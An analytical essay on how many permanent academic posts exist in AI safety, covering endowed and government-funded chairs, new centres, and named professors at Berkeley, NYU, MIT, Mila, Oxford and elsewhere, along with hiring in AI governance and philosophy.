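A donor can avoid the competition for faculty lines by endowing a chair. The university invests the gift and spends part of the income on the holder each year. Harvard has asked donors for $10 million per professorship in a campaign for "viewpoint diversity" on its faculty. University endowments typically pay out about 4.5 percent a year, so $10 million would provide about $450,000 annually, enough to cover a senior professor's salary and part of a research group.

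Byrnes doubts that such a chair would lead to much safety research. He suspects that universities would gladly accept a gift to endow a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They would probably then spend it on research their professors had already planned and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He contrasts this with funding a particular project led by someone like Russell or Jacob Steinhardt, which a donor can judge on its merits and compare with projects outside universities.

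Some endowed chairs have such loose terms that a safety chair set up the same way could easily end up paying for unrelated work. Binghamton University's *New endowed professorship at Watson College to focus on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a chair that was not meant for safety and is open to a professor in any discipline who uses AI in innovative ways. The college may "pivot if needed" to something else, and the income can go on travel, equipment, publication costs and student stipends, among other things.

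The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society has chairs for professors at the University of Toronto. In June 2024 the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024) announced that two of these chairs would go to David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, who were both already associate professors at the university.

Grosse and Duvenaud both work on AI safety, so Byrnes's fear that unrelated work would be relabelled as safety did not come true at Toronto. Grosse traces unexpected AI behaviour back to the training data that caused it. According to Goldberg (2026), he divides his time between Toronto and the alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Duvenaud, whose chair runs until 2029, recently finished an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

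The other half of his prediction looks right. The university called both men renowned AI safety experts when it announced the chairs, so the money went to professors who would very likely have worked on safety without it. The chairs also did not increase the number of permanent posts.

Byrnes's comparison leaves out retention. Universities can use chairs to keep professors, which Binghamton's president gave as one of the main reasons for having them. If the Toronto chairs stopped either man from leaving entirely for a company, they kept a safety professor at the university without changing anyone's research. People outside Toronto can't easily tell whether they did, and both men have worked for Anthropic while holding professorships.

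Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, is the Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University, according to Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. She too was already in the field. She had held a Schwartz Reisman Chair at Toronto, and an earlier Vector Institute profile listed AI alignment among her research interests. The new chair therefore moved an existing researcher from one university to another. Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* lists her as on leave from Toronto, so the field gains a post only if Toronto eventually hires another safety researcher in her place.

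A donor can therefore expect a reputable university to give a safety chair to a real safety researcher. Increasing the number of safety researchers is harder, because the donor would have to fund a new post and make sure it went to someone who did not already have a permanent one, such as a postdoc.

### Chairs that governments pay for

Canada has supported several safety researchers through two public schemes. The federal government funds both the Canada Research Chairs, for which universities nominate candidates, and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the research organisation CIFAR runs. Grosse has held both kinds, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at Toronto, holds a CIFAR chair and works on AI systems that take into account other people's welfare and freedom to act. David Lie, the director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, is a computer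 security expert with a Canada Research Chair in Secure and Reliable Systems, according to the institute.

The titles of these chairs follow the holders' interests, which is why Duvenaud's was in generative models. Canada funds safety research when a university puts forward someone who works on it, and would fund another subject if the university chose someone else. Holders also have ordinary university posts, so if they lost a chair they would lose research money and perhaps some relief from teaching, but they would keep their jobs.

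Britain's equivalent, the Turing AI Fellowship, is closer to a grant. The national research funder pays for it, and it lasts a fixed number of years. Philip Torr of Oxford, who is on the Future of Life Institute's list, has had one.

New York State also helps pay for permanent posts. Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), has advertised a tenured full professorship in trustworthy AI, with AI safety first on its list of suitable fields. SUNY covers part of the cost through a programme for recruiting established researchers.

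CISPA, a public research centre for cybersecurity in Saarland, Germany, makes a more generous offer. Its *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027* advertises a five-year tenure track leading to the equivalent of an endowed full professorship, with the safety of AI models and autonomous agents among the preferred fields. CISPA also pays for three full-time researchers throughout the tenure track, so a new professor starts with a group that depends on public budgets rather than on grants, as most American groups do. The post is open to all of trustworthy AI, so it may not go to a safety researcher.

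### Centres and the posts they bring

A university can open a centre for AI safety without adding a professor. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI began like this in 2016.

New York State has done something similar on a larger scale. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says it will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state to test advanced AI systems independently of the companies that make them. They will stay at their home institutions and use computers from Empire AI, the state's shared computing project, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). The two interim directors, Wing and Greg Morrisett, work at Columbia and Cornell Tech. Counting the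 centre's members as new safety professors would roughly double the world total, even though none of them would be a new hire.

Centres can have posts of their own if someone funds them. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, appoints tenure-track professors itself, though not for safety (Kempner Institute, *Faculty Roles*).

In January 2026, donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million for Binghamton University's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The same announcement promised $25 million from the state for capital spending. However, the university's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* calls the state's share "proposed" and says the university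 is still seeking the money for a permanent building.

The $30 million is operating money for the centre's leadership, faculty researchers and research, so Binghamton can spend all of it. As an endowment paying out 4.5 percent, it would have produced $1.35 million a year indefinitely, perhaps enough for four senior professors and little else. Operating money can pay for a larger staff sooner, but when it runs out the university will have to pay their salaries from other funds.

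By early December 2026, Binghamton University's *Open Faculty Positions in the School of Computing* listed four senior openings in AI safety, a large number for a school with just over 50 full-time faculty. Harvard, Penn State and Rice set aside none. One of Binghamton's openings is for an associate or full professor in "Safe AI and Society". The other three cover interpretability and alignment, secure AI and agents, and the foundations of AI safety, and Binghamton describes each as a "Senior Faculty-Level or Equivalent Position". The word "equivalent" leaves room for research staff on contracts, so Binghamton could fill all four jobs and add only one permanent professor.

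## Who holds the posts at Berkeley, NYU, MIT, Mila and other universities

Nineteen people appear on both the Future of Life Institute's list and the 80,000 Hours table of possible supervisors. Because two organisations with different purposes chose them, they are the closest thing academic AI safety has to an agreed core. Several now spend most or all of their working time outside the university.

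Here, a professor counts as full time if they are not on leave and have no large second job elsewhere. Staff directories are poor evidence of this, because departments usually list people on leave with everyone else under the same title. A professor's own account is better evidence, as is a recent sign of ordinary academic work, such as a promotion or a new doctoral student.

### Berkeley

Berkeley has three of the 19 professors, of whom only Stuart Russell still seems to work there full time. He joined the faculty in 1986, straight after his doctorate at Stanford, and holds an endowed chair in electrical engineering and computer sciences, a department he used to head. In 2022 he became the first director of a Berkeley centre on ethics, science and the public.

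The people around Russell have much less job security than he does. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded in 2016, lists seven research fellows, and five of them work with him. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside nonprofit, employs his assistant. In June 2026 CHAI had profiles of ten potential intern supervisors. Two were postdocs, one was a senior scientist and most of the others appeared to be doctoral students.

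Anca Dragan came to Berkeley in 2015 and was an assistant professor when the centre opened. She is now a tenured associate professor. Her laboratory studies how robots can work with and around people. She is also Google DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment, so she is very unlikely to be working full time at Berkeley.

In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan* still listed Berkeley as her only employer, and the centre's own page does not mention Google either. In her statement on the institute's page, Dragan doubted that current progress would lead to "general AI" soon, but she thought that even narrow AI tools could have catastrophic side effects and wanted designers to think about AI systems differently.

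Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 as a doctoral student at Stanford, and Berkeley hired him in 2019. He is now an associate professor of statistics and, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), also belongs to the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems.

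Unlike Dragan, Steinhardt has clearly kept a working group at Berkeley. LawZero's December 2025 biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*, describes him as running it alongside Transluce. McAleese's figures imply that either Steinhardt's group or David Krueger's had at least twelve full-time-equivalent researchers, well above the average for groups with a single professor. If Transluce closed for lack of donations, Steinhardt could immediately return to being a full-time professor. His students probably get less of his attention while he also runs Transluce, but they work on much the same problems as he does.

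Dawn Song moved to Berkeley from Carnegie Mellon in 2007 and is a full professor. She helped show that a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier misread it, which is clearly robustness research. Most of her career has been in computer security, and she is not among the 19. Whether she counts as a safety professor depends on how much of her security work one includes.

The Berkeley centre has grown a little since 2016, but not by adding alignment professors. It began with eight faculty members and now lists ten. Joseph Halpern of Cornell has dropped off, and three people have joined:

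- Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies learning and reasoning. Her entry still describes her move to Princeton in July 2018 as a future event.
- Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley who develops machine learning methods to study inequality and healthcare.
- Serina Chang, an assistant professor at Berkeley who uses AI to study human behaviour and public health.

Neither Pierson nor Chang is an alignment specialist, but both could be at Berkeley for decades, and some of their students may take up safety. One of Pierson's doctoral students already works on finding the training examples that teach a model undesirable behaviour. Tom Griffiths, the cognitive scientist among the founding faculty, has moved to Princeton.

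Berkeley has not replaced Dragan because she has not resigned, and a professor who is on leave or works mostly for another employer still holds the position. This may be worse for Berkeley's students than a resignation, since the department cannot hire someone else to do the supervising she no longer has time for. But if she ever returns, Berkeley would regain a tenured alignment professor without running a search.

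### New York University

New York University (NYU) hired Samuel Bowman in August 2016, according to The Org's *Sam Bowman*. He had finished his doctorate, on early neural network models for text, that year. In 2022 he started NYU's Alignment Research Group. He wrote in the announcement, posted on an NYU website, that language models were contributing to technologies far more powerful than researchers in his field were used to, that the potential harm was catastrophic, and that nobody looked prepared to manage it. He began work at Anthropic in June 2022.

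Bowman dates his leadership of the group to 2022–24, so he led it almost entirely while on leave. NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* described him as on leave until at least spring 2025. His own NYU page in 2024 extended that to at least the end of 2025 and said he expected to spend most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. By November 2025 he called it a "long-term leave" and gave no end date. In September 2026, more than four years after his leave began, Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* described him as an associate professor on "long-term leave".

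He was still advising research at NYU in 2024, but he had stopped taking on students. NYU's *Advising and Admissions* referred applicants for 2023–24 and 2024–25 to his colleagues in the Alignment Research Group. A group whose leader admits no students ends when its current students graduate, unless another professor brings in more.

The evidence conflicts on whether the group still exists. McAleese recorded it as closed in 2024, but NYU (2026) announced on 30 July that Microsoft had chosen it for a new alliance of outside researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses, and had given the group an unrestricted gift of $25,000. The announcement names Bowman and He He, a computer scientist, as the group's leaders.

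The announcement is good evidence that a group of that name still receives money, but weak evidence that Bowman leads it. It lists He He as an assistant professor, though she had been promoted by then, so the text was probably copied from an older description. Bowman's own account, that he stopped leading the group in 2024, is more reliable on the leadership. Most likely, the group survived under He He and other colleagues, and the closure McAleese recorded was the end of Bowman's active part in it.

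He He joined NYU in 2019, after a doctorate at Maryland, a postdoc at Stanford and a year at Amazon's cloud computing division. The NYU Center for Data Science listed her as an assistant professor in April 2025. By April 2026 she was an associate professor, according to *He He*, a page from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. American universities usually grant tenure with this promotion, but the title alone does not prove she has it.

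He He's interests have moved towards safety. The NYU Center for Data Science page *He He* describes her recent research as understanding large language models, making them more trustworthy and studying how people interact with them. With MATS, she supervises work on monitoring AI systems, testing them for dangerous capabilities and overseeing systems whose work is hard for people to check. At least one of her current doctoral students also works on safety-related questions. She and the linguist Tal Linzen jointly supervise Haolin Yang's project on the internal mechanisms of language models and how to control them, according to the center's page *Haolin Yang*.

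NYU lost its best-known alignment researcher but still has an active alignment professor, because it already had a second person in the field. Bowman's position is still in his name, and NYU has not refilled it. Bowman and He also jointly supervised Shi Feng, a postdoc until 2024, who is now an assistant professor at George Washington University and leads his own safety group there.

### MIT

Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021, a year before Bowman left for Anthropic, and was still there in July 2025, when MIT promoted him to "Associate Professor Without Tenure", according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*. Many universities do not have this intermediate rank. An associate professor at Berkeley has a permanent job, whereas Hadfield-Menell still has to pass a tenure review. He was one of seven people in the department to reach the rank that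 year, and the only one who worked on alignment.

MIT's engineering school granted tenure to ten people in 2026. Hadfield-Menell is not on the list in MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026* (2026), which is not concerning after five years. Jacob Andreas, who is on it, joined Hadfield-Menell's department in 2019 and got tenure in July 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*. On that timetable, Hadfield-Menell's decision would come in about 2028. Andreas works on language and on systems that can learn from human guidance, so a broad count of safety posts might include him too.

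Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. He describes three lines of work (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell*): examining the internals of AI models, learning reliably from human feedback, and designing the social and multi-agent structures needed to oversee AI systems. The third is unusual in a computer science department because it treats alignment as a problem for groups, in which an AI system may serve several people and also answer to a regulator.

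He has also taught introductory programming, robotics, a seminar on AI alignment, and a course on AI, decision-making and society. He added an ethics module to the robotics teaching. Most of his teaching has little to do with safety research and takes time away from it.

Job security does little to explain why Hadfield-Menell has stayed at his university while Bowman has been away, since Bowman had more of it. As an associate professor at NYU, Bowman has been able to spend over four years at a company and still have a job to go back to. Hadfield-Menell does not have tenure yet and would risk his position by leaving MIT for that long. A permanent post protects the holder's right to stay, but it also makes a long absence less risky. Outside work does not always lead to an absence, however. From 2020 to 2024 Hadfield-Menell was also an executive of Preamble AI, which sells AI safety services,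 and he was still promoted at MIT.

Max Tegmark has been at MIT since 2004 and has tenure in the physics department. He became known for his work in cosmology and later moved his research group into machine learning, including the study of how neural networks work internally. Like David Duvenaud at Toronto, he already had a permanent post when he took up safety. If he left, the department would most likely replace him with a physicist.

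Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, so his place on its list is not independent evidence that he belongs to the field, though few people would dispute that he does. It is unclear how he divides his time between his research group at MIT and the institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

### Mila and the Université de Montréal

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is one of the largest academic centres for AI in the world. Its professors hold their posts at partner universities, mainly the Université de Montréal and McGill University, which pay their salaries, set their teaching and decide on tenure. Mila provides them with colleagues, computing and a shared place to work.

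Academic titles can make permanent posts hard to count. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists Krueger as a "Core Academic Member" of Mila, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. He also holds a professorship in responsible AI from IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. Only the assistant professorship is a tenure-track job. The others bring research funding, status or colleagues. The page also lists him as a member of the Berkeley centre and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so a count of safety professors based on institute membership would include him three times.

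Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, when he became an assistant professor at Cambridge. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. He moved to the Université de Montréal in 2024, and CIFAR's *David Krueger* dates his chair to 2025. That year he also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Krueger wrote on his homepage, in a version from April 2026, that he was on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and not accepting new students. Mila's page, which was online in November, does not mention the leave.

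His reasons differed from those of professors who join AI companies. In its appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Evitable argues that most current work in AI safety is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard. It wants an indefinite pause in AI development, enforced by an international agreement to get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. It planned to build media coverage and allies during 2026, then make the US midterm elections a "referendum" on frontier AI. Evitable admits that the campaign could backfire by making AI a partisan issue or damaging the reputation of other safety researchers.

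A professor who believes this has good reason to stop supervising technical research, but Montreal loses his supervision for a year. His nonprofit began with his own money and about $40,000 in tentative commitments from donors, which is little to live on. He can return to his assistant professorship if the donations stop, although a year of campaigning will add few papers to his tenure case.

Yoshua Bengio has been a professor at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, and turned to safety late in his career. Goldman (2026) described him in January as one of the AI industry's most alarmed voices, though his latest research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He is not one of the 19, which shows how much we can leave out by counting only people who appear on both lists.

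Yoshua Bengio now gives most of his attention to LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it is developing a system intended to be honest, which could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on it. The directorship was not his permanent post, so giving it up left the university with no permanent post to refill. Goldman still described him as a professor there seven months after the launch.

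Of the Université de Montréal's two prominent safety professors, one was on leave in 2026 and the other was running his own organisation. The university still has some safety capacity in Dhanya Sridhar, an assistant professor in the same department and a member of Mila, who says in *Dhanya Sridhar* that she co-leads an IVADO working group on safe and aligned AI. Her main research combines machine learning with the study of cause and effect, so a strict count would probably treat her as a borderline case.

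### Other universities

At Toronto, Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud and Gillian Hadfield have all kept their positions while working elsewhere. Duvenaud, who returned from Anthropic, is one of the few professors to have come back to the same post after a long stretch at an AI company.

Oxford, like Berkeley, has three of the 19. Alessandro Abate, in the computer science department, works on verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will stay within set limits. Michael Osborne and Philip Torr are in engineering science. Osborne works on machine learning under uncertainty and supervised the doctorate of Michael Cohen of the Berkeley centre. Torr works mainly on computer vision and the reliability of neural networks. All three belong to ordinary departments, which have kept paying them since the university closed the better-known Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

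Cambridge lost its most visible technical safety professor when Krueger left in 2024. His resignation is the clearest among the cases here and the only one that certainly left a position open. It is unclear whether Cambridge gave that position to another safety researcher. Its two centres in the area, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, have long relied on grants to fund most of their researchers.

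Far more people at Stanford are connected with safety than specialise in it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists three directors and 19 affiliated faculty, and none of these 22 people is among the 19 professors on both lists. Two of the affiliates have retired, and four work in medicine or biomedical data science.

The one-line research descriptions of the centre's 39 graduate students give a better idea of what it does. Seven students work on satellite navigation or on finding positions on the Moon, many others work on the safety of robots and vehicles, and two name AI alignment as their subject. The centre's membership therefore overstates many times over how many people Stanford trains in alignment, though methods for proving that an aircraft's software is reliable may turn out to matter for language models.

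Carnegie Mellon hired Vincent Conitzer from Duke in 2022. Conitzer, a full professor, studies how AI agents can cooperate with each other and with people, and has held a part-time post at Oxford. His colleague Zico Kolter worked on a well-known 2023 attack that used strings of odd characters to make chatbots answer harmful requests, and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter's main field is robust machine learning, so Carnegie Mellon's total depends on whether robustness research counts as safety work, as Berkeley's does because of Song.

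Several universities depend on one person each for this work. At Wisconsin, Sharon Li has worked since 2020 on teaching models to recognise inputs unlike anything in their training, rather than answer them confidently and wrongly. At ETH Zurich, Florian Tramèr has studied attacks on machine learning systems since 2022. Jaime Fisac works on safe robots and human-AI interaction at Princeton, and Victor Veitch on language models and causality at Chicago. Roman Yampolskiy, at Louisville, was already in the field in 2016, like Russell.

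Yaodong Yang of Peking University is on neither list. His team became known in 2023 for a training method that scores a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harm, so that developers can limit harm rather than just weigh it against helpfulness.

### How many of the 19 work full time

Recent evidence shows what eight of the 19 are doing. Only three of those eight work full time in their posts.

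| Professor | University and rank | Situation in 2026 | Full time in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley, full professor | Leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Yes |
| He He | NYU, associate professor | Supervises doctoral students in safety-related work | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, associate professor without tenure | Leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group | Yes |
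| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, associate professor | Also chief executive of Transluce | No |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto, associate professor | Also on Anthropic's alignment team | No |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley, associate professor | Directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | No |
| David Krueger | Montréal, assistant professor | On leave for the year, leading Evitable | No |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU, associate professor | On leave at Anthropic since 2022 | No |
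| Abate, Conitzer, Fisac, Jin, Li, Osborne, Tegmark, Torr, Tramèr, Veitch, Yampolskiy | Various | On both lists, which do not record leave or outside jobs | Unconfirmed |

The number working full time is therefore at least three and at most 14, and probably nearer 14. The eight include several of the best-known people in the field, whom companies and donors are keenest to recruit and whose absences are well documented. A professor of verification at Oxford, for example, is less likely to be running an AI company's safety team. Around ten of the 19 is a reasonable guess, but only checking all eleven remaining people would settle it.

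The check also lowers the count of the field. Removing Bowman left 21 people, and Dragan should come off too because her main job is at Google, which leaves 20. Counting only full-time professors would also exclude Krueger, Steinhardt and Grosse, leaving at most 17.

The effect of each absence depends on what the professor does instead. Steinhardt and Grosse can still supervise students at their universities, and both spend the rest of their time on safety. Bowman and Dragan also work on safety, probably with more computing power than any university could offer, but they are of little use to doctoral applicants. Krueger has stopped taking students for now. For training new researchers, these five professors are currently equivalent to perhaps two full-time ones.

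No university has more than three of the 19, so each university's work in the field is fragile. NYU coped with Bowman's absence because He He was already there. Berkeley still has Russell and part of Steinhardt's time. Wisconsin, ETH Zurich or Princeton could lose most of its work in the field if one professor left. Oxford is better placed, with three professors in two departments, although two of them are known mainly for verification and computer vision and might not describe AI safety as their subject.

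## Permanent posts in AI governance, law and philosophy

None of the 19 professors on both lists works mainly in a law school, a school of public policy or a philosophy department. People who study how to govern AI are spread across the university because they came to it from older subjects. Nicholas Caputo, for example, is a law graduate and an assistant professor at the Washington centre of Johns Hopkins University. According to Johns Hopkins University's *Nicholas Caputo*, he starts from the problem of keeping powerful, expert decision-makers under democratic authority, which lawyers debated long before AI. A political scientist is more likely to ask how governments come to regulate a technology, and a philosopher is more likely to ask what an AI system ought to value. Each question belongs to a different department, with its own job market and tenure standards.

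Few job titles name the field. Gillian Hadfield's chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins does, but Caputo's title is just assistant professor. Peter Henderson of Princeton has a law degree and a computer science doctorate, and holds a joint post in computer science and public affairs. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Peter Henderson*, he works on building safe and capable AI systems and on using law and policy to steer AI. He could therefore be counted as a technical professor, a governance professor, or both. Neither Johns Hopkins nor Princeton has a law school, so a search of law faculties would miss Caputo and Henderson.

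Researchers disagree about what AI governance is. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defines it as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, before or after a model's release. The 1,178 papers it covers include work on alignment, so by this definition many of the technical professors at Berkeley and MIT are governance researchers.

The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'AI safety'* has three self-declared experts: Raphaël Millière, an associate professor of philosophy; Fazl Barez, a senior researcher; and Paul Röttger, a departmental lecturer, which at Oxford is normally a fixed-term job. Only Millière clearly has a permanent post. Oddly, the listing includes none of the three Oxford professors among the 19.

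Job listings help to count these posts only in philosophy. The American Political Science Association's *eJobs Data* (2026) sorts advertisements by traditional subfields such as American and comparative politics, so it does not identify AI governance jobs. Political science postings in the first half of the 2025–26 academic year were down on the year before. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI posts in law schools.

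### What these posts cost

A philosopher or legal scholar needs far less outside money than an alignment professor, because most of the work is reading and writing and doesn't require a research group or much computing. Salaries are often lower as well. A California State University department advertised an assistant professorship in philosophy of technology at $86,000 to $90,000 a year on the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list for digital humanities scholars. The Berkeley computer scientist on the third step of the salary scale gets $122,100. Part of that gap exists because California State generally pays less than the University of California.

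The cheaper posts usually come with more teaching. The University of Guelph in Ontario, in its job advertisement *Assistant Professor, Philosophy, Tenure Track*, seeks a specialist in AI ethics to teach five courses a year. Up to half of the teaching would be for a digital humanities programme that needs people to teach introductory Python and data visualisation. This leaves less time for research but makes the post more secure, because the university needs someone to teach those courses whatever donors think of AI safety. In a survey of 14 disciplines, full-time tenure-track philosophers taught more undergraduates on average than their counterparts in any other discipline, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *HDS4 Philosophy Profile*.

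A professor who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users needs records of real conversations, which the companies hold. Hiring more governance professors would not by itself give universities that data. Strauss and colleagues found that only 6 percent of university papers in their sample dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The figure for company papers was lower still, at 4 percent, even though companies have the records.

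### The demand for philosophers of AI

Philosophy departments are creating AI posts quickly. In *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, an article for the news site Inside Higher Ed, Palmer (2026) reported that more than a dozen had announced searches for AI-focused tenure-track faculty between the start of autumn and mid-October. They included Purdue University, the University of Illinois at Chicago and the Georgia Institute of Technology.

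Student demand is one reason for these posts. Cameron Buckner, who has held an endowed chair in the subject at the University of Florida since 2024, told Palmer that his department has no trouble filling its undergraduate course on ethics, data and technology. Another reason is administrators' interest in AI. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, said that many departments struggle to get any hire approved, and that "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now". His own department had just made its first tenure-track hire in years. Harvard's dean of science used the same reasoning when he built his request for new posts around AI.

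Few of these posts are likely to be in AI safety. The questions Palmer gives as examples are what it means to have a mind and what counts as knowledge. Recent advertisements elsewhere are similarly broad:

- Guelph wants a specialist in AI ethics.
- The University of South Carolina, in *The Department of Philosophy is hiring in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence!*, sought an assistant professor to start in August 2026.
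- Baylor University wants someone in the ethics of technology and AI from August 2027, according to Academic Keys' *Assistant to Associate Professor, Tenure-Track* (2026).
- San José State University is hiring in philosophy of technology, also from August 2027, and will consider people who study almost any technology, according to PhilJobs' *Assistant Professor in Philosophy of Technology*.

A philosopher who works on AI safety could apply for any of the four posts, but none of the departments made AI safety the specialism. If a quarter of the searches Palmer counted led to hiring someone who works mainly on safety, the field would gain three or four professors, though the actual share is probably lower.

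The best long-run figures come from Charles Lassiter's *AI and jobs in academic philosophy* (2026). Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, searched advertisements on PhilJobs, the main job board for philosophers in the English-speaking world, for mentions of AI and related terms such as machine learning and robotics. The share that mentioned them rose from about 1 percent in 2013 to 16 percent in 2025, and passed 20 percent in partial data for 2026. Among the AI advertisements, tenure-track jobs have outnumbered fixed-term ones in every complete year since 2016, which suggests departments expect to need these people for a long time.

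Lassiter checked his method and found that roughly 11 percent of the advertisements he counted may not be about AI. He also missed some that used phrases like "explainability" and "trustworthy AI", which are among the terms closest to safety. He put the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15 percent, which is small compared with a sixteenfold rise. But he counted an advertisement that mentions AI in passing the same as one for a post devoted to it.

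Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, pointed out that the share of advertisements mentioning AI rose between 2023 and 2025 because the total number of advertisements fell, while the number mentioning AI did not grow. According to Meyvis, only a couple of hundred advertisements had appeared in 2026 by late June. A fifth of those would be about 40, including postdocs and other temporary jobs.

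Philosophy as a whole is shrinking. American philosophy departments hired 410 permanent faculty for 2023–24, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but had lost an average of 620 a year over the previous two years, more than half of them through retirement. Many of the AI posts probably replace professors of other subjects.

Philosophers disagree about how good the new appointments will be. Brian Leiter, who runs a widely read blog on the profession, expects many to be weak because so few philosophers have expertise in AI (Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge as you thought it was*, 2026). Meyvis replied that almost nobody in any field has long experience with generative AI, and that philosophers have often led the way when everyone was ignorant.

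For AI safety, it matters more whether the people hired stay with the subject. When the news site Daily Nous republished Lassiter's analysis as *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, one reader advised job-seekers to publish just enough on AI to qualify, then return to their preferred topics once hired. Tenure would protect them. Another reader, who regretted the boom, thought it would shape research for a long time even if AI turned out to be a fad, because the new professors would train students in the subject. Both are probably right about some of the new hires. Whether a hire stays with AI depends partly on whether a philosopher can build a career on it.

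In *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg 2026), Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins says that much philosophy of AI has sat on the margins of the discipline and that many who work on it have had to do so alone. Lazar is the executive editor of a new annual volume and conference meant to change this. A respected place to publish should help assistant professors get tenure for work on AI, making them less tempted to drop it.

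### Four careers

Stephen Casper's post is the clearest addition to the field. He is an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, where the Belfer Center (2026) introduced him in September as one of its new faculty for the year. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him in June for the podcast *Doom Debates*, described the job as a new tenure-track post. Casper had just finished a doctorate in computer science at MIT, where he tampered with the internals of AI models to find out how harmfully they could behave and to make them harder to misuse. He is also affiliated with Harvard's engineering school (Harvard Kennedy School, *Stephen Casper*).

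Casper told Shapira that about half of his work is now governance. He said he moved into AI safety in 2018 after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent and would like AI development to slow down. He also wants less research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries more about the companies and governments that control powerful AI than about AI escaping control. The MATS page *Stephen Casper* nevertheless lists "Alignment Training Methods" among his areas.

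Casper's main example is the history of image generators. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filtered training data and strict controls, and Casper has found no sign that any online community regularly used it to make fake sexual images of real people. Stable Diffusion, released four months later, was about as capable, but anyone could download it and its training data included a lot of pornography. Fake nude images have since become easy to make. Casper concludes that one careful company cannot make AI safe while others release similar tools without safeguards, so governments have to put limits on the whole industry. The argument is good for cases where a weaker or less careful developer can soon catch up, but it applies less well to a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone copied it, which was Shapira's worry.

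Casper has promised never to work for a big technology company, so he is less likely than most to leave for one. He still needs money, though. He told Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, that he would accept funds from AI companies through a third party, and mentioned the uncertainty over federal science funding.

Sayash Kapoor describes himself in *Sayash Kapoor* as an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley's School of Information, where he will start in autumn 2027 after a doctorate in computer science at Princeton. He studies how to test AI agents, how open and transparent companies are about their models, and how outsiders can report flaws in them. Much of this overlaps with AI safety, but he calls it AI evaluation and evidence-based policy, and he would probably object to being called an AI safety researcher. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and writes a newsletter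 arguing that AI is a normal technology. His fellowship project at the Mozilla Foundation, described in *Sayash Kapoor*, set out to challenge "fundamental misconceptions" in American debates about AI safety.

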